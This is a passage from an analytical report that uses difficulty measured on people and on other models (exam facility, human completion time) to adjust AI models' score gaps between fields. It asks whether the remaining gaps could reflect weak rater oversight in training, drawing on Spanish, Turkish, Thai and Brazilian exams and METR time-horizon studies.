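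Säuberli and colleagues suggest two reasons why the results for history and economics differed from those for reading. One is that more of the history and economics questions had pictures, which the text-only models received as written descriptions. The other is that history and economics require recalling facts, while a reading question supplies the text.

Some of these difficulties depend on the prompt. On a part of the GMAT business-school exam that combines text with tables, GPT-5 scored 16.0% with ordinary step-by-step prompting, while human testers scored 59.2%. When Tang and colleagues told GPT-5 to match the text to the table before calculating, it scored 71.9%. An analyst who compared fields using the first prompt might mistake the effect of an unsuitable prompt for a weakness in whichever field had more tables.

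Unusual spelling also makes questions harder for models. In the Spelling Bee, 83% to 91% of players found words such as "data", "loll" and "acai", but 94% to 98% of the model configurations missed them. Players could use hints about starting letters and word length, which may have helped. This difficulty probably matters little in law or physics, but it shows that most models can miss a question that most people find easy.

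### Estimating difficulty from other models

When human difficulty is a poor guide to model difficulty, an analyst could instead estimate difficulty from other models' answers, as Kordi and colleagues recommend. They tested their model-based estimates on Qwen3 models, which had not supplied any of the original answers, and found that accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest.

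Human labels predicted model difficulty much less well in these data. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in a mathematics benchmark, and in MMLU-Pro the correlation for the same measure was −0.28. But answer length, school grade and number of steps are only rough indicators of human difficulty, so the comparison does not show how well facility measured on people would have predicted model difficulty.

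The questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for other models, more so than for people. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, pairwise correlations between four models' results on individual questions ranged from 0.40 to 0.52, while the correlation between a model and people in the medical exams was at most 0.27. A difficulty score from other models therefore tends to have a steeper slope and remove more of the gap between fields than a score from people. It reflects rare facts, awkward formats and anything else that makes questions hard for models in general.

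If developers trained the other models in similar ways, a difficulty score based on those models' errors also treats the effects of weak oversight as difficulty. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. The models most useful for estimating difficulty for a strong model are therefore also the most likely to share its errors. Those shared errors could come from the same training text, wrong answer keys or similar raters, and the score treats them all as difficulty.

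Suppose a model does 0.9 logits worse in field B: 0.15 because the questions are harder for people, 0.35 because of rare facts and other difficulties specific to models, and 0.4 because of weak oversight. Adjusting for human difficulty leaves 0.75 logits, nearly twice the effect of oversight. Now suppose difficulty is estimated from other models' answers instead, and weak oversight lowered those models' performance in field B by 0.3 logits. Field B then looks 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.8 logits harder, and adjusting for that difference with a slope of 1 leaves 0.1 logits, a quarter of the true effect of oversight.

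The two results are upper and lower limits on the true gap in this example, but they wouldn't be if field B had an advantage that people's results don't show. If its facts were unusually common in training text, the 0.35 would become −0.35 and the raw gap would be 0.2. Adjusting for human difficulty would then leave 0.05 logits and adjusting for model difficulty would leave 0.1, both well below the true 0.4.

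The most direct remedy is to estimate difficulty from the errors of base models, which are trained on text but not on raters' judgements. Those errors reflect hard questions, rare facts and wrong answer keys, so a gap between fields that remains after adjusting for them is more likely to come from later training. Later training also includes tasks that a computer can score, which could help mathematics more than law, so the gap may not come from raters. Recent web text also contains many answers written by models trained on raters' judgements, so newer base models may have learned some of the same errors.

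Base models may struggle with much the same questions as their trained versions. Säuberli and colleagues tested both kinds and got very similar results, with the trained versions slightly closer to students. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) also found that trained versions generally came closer to students' choices of wrong answer, especially among larger models. Both comparisons average over whole tests, so they could miss a difference between base and trained models in one field. Base models are worse at following instructions, and an analyst would have to check that this doesn't lower their scores more in one field's format than in the other's.

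The group of models also has to make enough different mistakes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues describe a study in which ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty of 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam. They also warn that if the test takers are too alike, the estimated difficulties bunch together and become unreliable for easy questions. Bunching alone would not change the adjustment, because if every difference in difficulty halved, the slope would double. The unreliability is a problem, and it grows as models improve and more questions have no wrong answers from which to estimate difficulty. Adding older, weaker models provides more errors, but questions that were hard for a model in 2023 may not be hard for one in 2026.

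An analyst can also adjust directly for sources of difficulty, without using other models. These include whether an answer has a Wikipedia article, whether it is a number and whether the question includes a table. Such features don't depend on raters' judgement, but they may still affect how well raters check answers, since a rater who looks things up will have more trouble with a fact that has no article. Adjusting for Wikipedia coverage could therefore remove part of the effect of weak oversight, even though quiz players, who answered from memory, did about equally well with and without an article.

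## What remains of the gaps between fields after adjustment

Several studies publish models' scores by field along with a measure of how hard the questions are, but they rarely combine the two. The adjusted gaps below are therefore this report's own rough calculations from published averages.

### Four Spanish health examinations

Spain ranks applicants for specialty training with parallel exams in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. All four use questions with four options, award three points for a right answer and deduct one for a wrong one. García-Hidalgo and colleagues gave the 839 valid questions from January 2026 to 12 model configurations. These were GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral and an expert prompt. Each configuration answered each question once, and the best got 94.8% right. The models are more recent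 than those in most studies of this kind, although developers have since released newer ones.

Of the 839 questions, 828 have complete data from candidates and models. The faculty column covers all 839 and shows how often teaching staff agreed with the official answer.

| | Questions | Candidates correct | Models correct | Faculty agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 203 | 67.7% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
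| Pharmacy | 206 | 65.6% | 94.6% | 93.7% |
| Nursing | 210 | 61.7% | 92.9% | 93.2% |
| Psychology | 209 | 55.2% | 89.8% | 88.1% |

Candidates, models and faculty all did best in medicine and worst in psychology. The models' gap between those two fields is 6.1 percentage points. In log-odds, the calculation is:

- Models: 3.14 − 2.17 = 0.97
- Candidates: 0.74 − 0.21 = 0.53
- Adjusted gap: 0.97 − 0.53 = 0.44

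If the psychology questions had been as easy for candidates as the medicine questions, the models would have scored about 93.7% on them, 2.1 points below their score in medicine. The adjustment removes about two-thirds of the gap in percentage points. The same calculation reduces the gap between medicine and nursing from 3.0 points to 1.4, and the gap with pharmacy from 1.3 to 0.8.

Chance could explain the remaining gap between medicine and psychology. Judging by how much the models' scores vary from question to question, the difference between the two fields has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The raw gap of 6.1 points is much larger than that, but the adjusted gap of 2.1 points is only slightly larger.

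Subtracting the candidates' gap from the models' gap assumes a slope of 1, and a rough check suggests that the true slope is close to that. Candidates scored 24.4% on the 147 questions where their most popular answer was wrong and about 71% on the rest, a difference of 2.0 logits. The models scored 79.5% and 96.2%, a difference of 1.9 logits. This implies a slope of about 0.9, which would leave an adjusted gap of 0.49 logits. Correcting everyone's scores for guessing would instead leave 0.32 logits, though the penalty for wrong answers presumably discouraged some candidates from guessing.

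A bigger problem is that different people took each exam. The adjusted gap disappears if the psychology candidates were 0.44 logits more able than the medical candidates, and doubles if they were 0.44 logits less able.

Measuring question difficulty by faculty's answers instead of candidates' reverses the result. Faculty did 1.49 logits worse in psychology than in medicine, while the models did 0.97 worse. After adjustment, the models therefore did 0.52 logits better in psychology than in medicine. This figure is fragile because faculty disagreed with the official answer on only six medicine questions, and it may partly reflect faulty answer keys. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also warn that the comparison isn't independent, since the same key scores both faculty and models.

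Psychology also had the most questions on which candidates preferred a wrong answer, 54 compared with 22 in medicine. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys, but probably not many, because the models chose the keyed answer on most questions of this kind across the four exams.

### Images and near-perfect scores

The researchers showed the models the images in the medicine exam but withheld them in the nursing and pharmacy exams. The psychology exam had no images. In medicine, the models scored 89.9% on questions that used images and 96.6% on the others. In nursing and pharmacy, they scored 71.2% on questions that used images and 95.1% on the others.

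Excluding image questions widens the models' lead in medicine over psychology from 6.1 points to 6.8. Image questions have a larger effect in nursing. Ten of the 20 nursing image questions had no candidate data, so the main analysis left them out. GPT-5.2 at high effort missed at least nine of those ten. Its gap between medicine and nursing is 9 points with the ten questions included and about 5 without them, but this difference has little to do with its knowledge of nursing.

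Scores close to 100% also make log-odds unstable. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 at high effort and Claude Haiku 4.5 have similar gaps between medicine and psychology in percentage points, but very different gaps in log-odds.

| | Errors in medicine | Errors in psychology | Raw gap | Raw gap in logits | After subtracting candidates' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 1 of 203 | 16 of 210 | 7.1 points | 2.81 | 2.28 |
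| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 of 203 | 37 of 210 | 6.8 points | 0.57 | 0.03 |

Difficulty for candidates seems to explain nearly all of Haiku's gap and very little of GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2's figure depends on the only error it made in medicine. Two more errors there would have reduced its raw gap from 2.81 logits to 1.70, and a second run could easily have produced them.

### How well candidates' difficulty predicts the models'

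Across the 828 questions, the share of candidates who answered a question correctly had a correlation of 0.40 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.45) with the share of configurations that did. But 80.7% of the questions were answered correctly by all 12 configurations, and a ceiling like this lowers the correlation.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues used a simulation to test whether this ceiling explains the low correlation. They assumed that questions are hard for models in exactly the order they are hard for candidates, and that models have the same advantage over candidates, in logits, on every question. They set this advantage so that the simulated models matched the real models' average score. The expected correlation was 0.63, and none of 2,000 simulations produced one as low as 0.40. The simulation also predicted 51 questions that all 12 configurations would get right and most candidates would get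 wrong. There were actually 147 such questions, which only partly overlap with the 147 described above.

The ceiling therefore doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, and some of the difficulty seems to be specific to models. The correlation ranged from 0.30 in medicine to 0.49 in psychology, but the researchers don't treat these differences as established because they ran each configuration only once. Even if the remaining 2.1-point gap between medicine and psychology is real, it could come from model-specific difficulty rather than from anything in training.

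### Other medical examinations

A Turkish medical exam avoids the problem of different candidates because the same graduates take both of its papers, one on basic and one on clinical medical sciences. *The role of artificial intelligence in medical education* (Koçak, Oğuz and Akçalı, 2025) reports that candidates averaged 51.63 correct answers out of 120 in basic sciences and 63.95 in clinical sciences, while ChatGPT 4 got 103 and 110. ChatGPT 4's raw gap is 5.8 percentage points, or 0.60 logits, and the candidates' gap is 0.41 logits. Subtracting the candidates' gap from ChatGPT 4's leaves 0.18 logits, or about 1.5 percentage points.

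As in Spain, difficulty for candidates seems to account for most of the gap. But with 120 questions per paper, even the raw gap could be due to chance. The candidates' averages also count blank answers as wrong, and on some basic science questions nearly 80% of candidates gave no answer. If they skipped those questions to save time, the questions may be easier than they look. The researchers collected the answers in April 2024, so the model is well out of date.

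Wojtas, Pak and Górski (2026), in *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in the Polish State Specialization Examination*, show how large a gap the mix of questions could create for newer models. They gave 240 questions on anaesthesiology and intensive care to five models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored 87.4% on questions that at least half of the examinees got right, and 66.3% on the harder ones. About 17% of the questions were hard, and the models' overall score was 83.8%. If half the questions in a second field were hard, the models would score about 77% there, a gap of about 7 points, even if they were equally good at both fields. The correlations between examinees' and models' results were 0.36 and 0.35 in two sessions, close to the Spanish figure.

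Kaewboonlert, Poontananggul and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Associated With the Accuracy of Large Language Models*, went a step further and put difficulty into a regression with other features of the question. They used 282 questions modelled on Thailand's medical licensing exam, which third-year students had also taken. The regression predicted whether a model was right from five things:

- the share of students who answered correctly
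- the number of words
- whether the question contained a negative such as "not" or "except"
- whether it described a clinical case
- how well it separated strong students from weak ones.

Difficulty mattered for all four models tested. For GPT-4, each additional 10 points of facility raised the log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.45, with a wide 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.75. The other four features had no clear effect on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Microsoft Bing. Google Bard did worse on questions with negatives, but only 24 questions had one, so the study could easily have missed a similar effect in the other models.

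The questions covered general principles and ten areas such as the heart and the nervous system, but the regression has no term for field, so it gives no adjusted gap. The raw scores suggest that the adjusted gap would have differed between models. GPT-3.5 got 85% of the questions on general principles right but only about 60% of the others, while GPT-4 got 90% and 88%. For difficulty alone to explain GPT-3.5's gap, students would have had to score nearly 40 points higher on general principles than on the rest. All four models date from January 2024 or earlier and are out of date.

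### Mathematics and science in Brazil's ENEM

The subjects on Brazil's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, differ more than branches of medicine do. In *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, Locatelli, Miranda and colleagues (2024) gave the 2022 exam to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MariTalk, a model trained on Portuguese text. They used the version for people with impaired vision, which describes every image in words. They also published results for students, divided into eight groups by family wealth and education.

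| | Languages | Humanities | Natural sciences | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 87% | 58% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 93% | 71% | 23% |
| MariTalk | 82% | 95% | 72% | 29% |
| Students, least advantaged group | 68% | 66% | 24% | 27% |
| Students, most advantaged group | 90% | 88% | 60% | 68% |

Models did worse in mathematics and science than in the other two subjects. Students did too, so difficulty may explain part of the gap, but Locatelli and colleagues doubt that it is the main reason. They suggest that mathematics and science questions more often require several steps of reasoning, which models of that time handled badly.

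GPT-4's gap between humanities and mathematics is 70 points, or 3.8 logits. The students' gap is 1.2 to 1.7 logits, depending on the group, so more than half of GPT-4's gap remains after subtracting theirs.

The paper describes the student figures used in this calculation as average percentages of correct answers, but every one matches a whole number of questions, such as 34 or 35 out of 50. Averages over thousands of students would not do that. The figures may instead show the share of questions on which a group's most popular answer was right, which is a poor substitute for facility.

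GPT-4's 23% in mathematics is barely above the 20% that random guessing would give with five options. The researchers limited each answer to a single token, a unit of text no longer than a word, so the models could not write out any intermediate steps. Students could presumably use scrap paper. Much of the remaining gap may therefore come from the test conditions.

Later results fit this explanation. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 text-only questions from the ENEM and four other Brazilian entrance exams. The models averaged 93.9% in the human sciences and 62.7% in mathematics. But OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 93.8% in mathematics and 94.5% in natural sciences, close to its overall score of 94.6%. These models are now out of date too, and some may have been trained on the published exams.

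The questions were equally hard for students whichever model answered them, so a gap that averages 31 points but nearly vanishes in the best models depends largely on the models. The original gap was also the opposite of what the oversight explanation predicts, because mathematics had the most errors even though its answers are among the easiest to check. Someone who ranked fields by GPT-4's errors on the 2022 exam and assumed that the worst field had the worst ratings would have picked mathematics.

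### Human completion time as a scale

Exam questions take minutes, but models increasingly do work that takes people hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long people need for it. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Models usually finish faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

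In 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared fields by estimating horizons on nine existing benchmarks. The probability of success is

p = c + (1 − c)σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

where t is the task's human completion time, h is the model's horizon and c is the chance of guessing correctly. This has the form of the three-parameter model from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At β = 0.6, the average in METR's own software tasks, each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8.

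If a benchmark publishes results for individual tasks or for easy and hard groups, METR estimates both the horizon h and β. If it publishes only an overall score, METR assumes β is 0.6 and finds the horizon that would produce that score.

In science questions, competition mathematics and software, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. In computer use, where a model operates programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. With a slope of 0.6 in both fields, the adjusted gap is 3.2 to 4.0 logits. A model that completed half of the mathematics problems of a given length would complete 2% to 4% of computer tasks of the same length.

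This is the largest adjusted gap in any of these studies, but weak oversight is an unlikely cause. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to score, which makes them easy to train on. OSWorld's developers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they examined on that computer-use benchmark, so a model could choose the right action and still fail by missing the button. METR adds that clicking may not explain the poor results on WebArena, a second computer-use benchmark, where models can read a web page's structure as text.

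### How far human time can be trusted

Many of the human times are rough estimates. For one mathematics benchmark, a METR researcher attempted 28 problems and used the results to estimate times for each level of difficulty. For a programming benchmark, the same researcher relied on how long they had taken to solve similar problems while preparing for job interviews. A comparison between the two fields therefore assumes that this person was equally quick at both.

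METR's own software tasks have better data. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), several engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each. Even for these tasks, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If two fields had errors of that size in opposite directions, their horizons would differ by a factor of about 5 from error alone. That could explain all the variation between 50 and 200 minutes, but not a 40-fold gap.

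Adjusting for human time also works only if that time predicts which tasks models fail, and sometimes it barely does. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the relationship looked strong for GPT-4 Turbo but weak for the more accurate Gemini 2.5 Pro. When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its few errors may have more to do with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys than with how long the questions take people.

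When the slope is close to zero, the estimated horizon can be implausibly long. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. By METR's extrapolation, its accuracy would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR therefore left out benchmarks on which more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25. Assuming a slope of 0.6 when the real one was much steeper also made one model's programming horizon look much longer than it was.

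The gap in computer use has changed considerably since then. The news site gentic.news reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 82.8% on OSWorld-Verified, above the human baseline of 72.4%. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) introduces a harder successor, whose 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable for its software tasks, so comparing fields at that level would need longer tasks in each.

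### Tasks that are hard to score

METR also reports that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. The tasks are the same and only the scoring changes, so how long the tasks take people can't explain the difference. If researchers used automatic tests in one field and human judgement in another, they could find a gap even if the models were equally good at both.

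METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

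These results and the improvement in mathematics on the Brazilian exams fit Karpathy's argument about automatic checking. Newsroom America likewise attributes gains in code and mathematics to reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. But judgement tasks may also be harder in ways that completion time doesn't capture, and none of this evidence involves raters who were misled.

### Twenty-two kinds of work

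*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison of fields by human time. In it, 41 models attempted text-based tasks from 22 job families, and experienced workers rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The workers also estimated how long each task would take a person.

| | Acceptable answers | Average human time | Change in log-odds when human time is ten times longer |
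|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 |
| All job families | 60.0% | not given | −0.27 |

Models did 9.3 points better on healthcare tasks than on computing tasks, a gap of 0.39 logits. But computing tasks took people about five times as long. Adjusting for this with the overall slope of −0.27 removes 0.20 logits and leaves 0.19, or about 4.5 points. (The calculation assumes that task lengths are spread out similarly in both fields.)

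The remaining gap depends heavily on which slope is used. Computing's own slope would leave a gap of 0.18 logits, while healthcare's would leave 0.35. Mertens and colleagues also re-estimated the slope in METR's original software data and got −1.08, four times as steep as their own. Using that slope would remove 0.78 logits and put computing ahead. They argue that errors in the workers' time estimates are unlikely to explain the difference in slopes, because the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5. They think a more likely reason is that METR's tasks have more clearly defined solutions.

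Adjusting for task length widens the gap for law. Models did 5.8 points worse on legal tasks than on computing tasks, even though the legal tasks were about half as long. At equal length, the overall slope implies a gap of about 7.8 points. But the slope for legal tasks alone has a standard error of 0.20, which is too large to tell whether models find longer legal tasks harder.

A bigger concern for anyone interested in oversight is that the study relied on workers to judge whether the answers were good enough. The models would look better at healthcare than they are if healthcare workers overlooked more errors than programmers did, and worse at law if lawyers had stricter standards. Weak checking can therefore hide errors in the test as well as cause them in training, and adjusting for how long tasks take people corrects neither problem. An exam with a reliable answer key avoids the grading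 problem. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and Mertens and colleagues found that newer ones had improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks.

### The adjusted gaps side by side

None of these studies measures how well raters can check answers in each field, so they can't show whether the adjusted gaps are larger in fields where raters check answers less well. In the table, a positive gap means models did better in the field named first. Figures in brackets are in logits.

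| Fields | Difficulty measure | Raw gap | Adjusted gap | Remaining explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and psychology, Spain | Candidates' facility | 6.1 points (0.97) | 2.1 points (0.44) | Chance, different candidates, difficulty specific to models |
| Medicine and psychology, Spain | Faculty agreement with the key | 6.1 points (0.97) | −1.6 points (−0.52) | Very few faculty errors in medicine, disputed keys |
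| Clinical and basic medical sciences, Turkey | Candidates' average scores | 5.8 points (0.60) | 1.5 points (0.18) | Chance, questions left blank |
| Humanities and mathematics, Brazil, GPT-4 | Students' results by social group | 70 points (3.8) | 32 to 42 points (2.1 to 2.6) | No room for working, doubtful student figures |
| Mathematics, science or software and computer use, early 2025 | Human completion time | Not comparable | (3.2 to 4.0) | Inaccurate clicks, rough timings, assumed slope |
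| Healthcare and computing jobs | Human completion time | 9.3 points (0.39) | 4.5 points (0.19) | Unequal slopes, different standards among workers |
| Computing and legal jobs | Human completion time | 5.8 points (0.23) | 7.8 points (0.31) | Stricter lawyers, uncertain legal slope, weak oversight |
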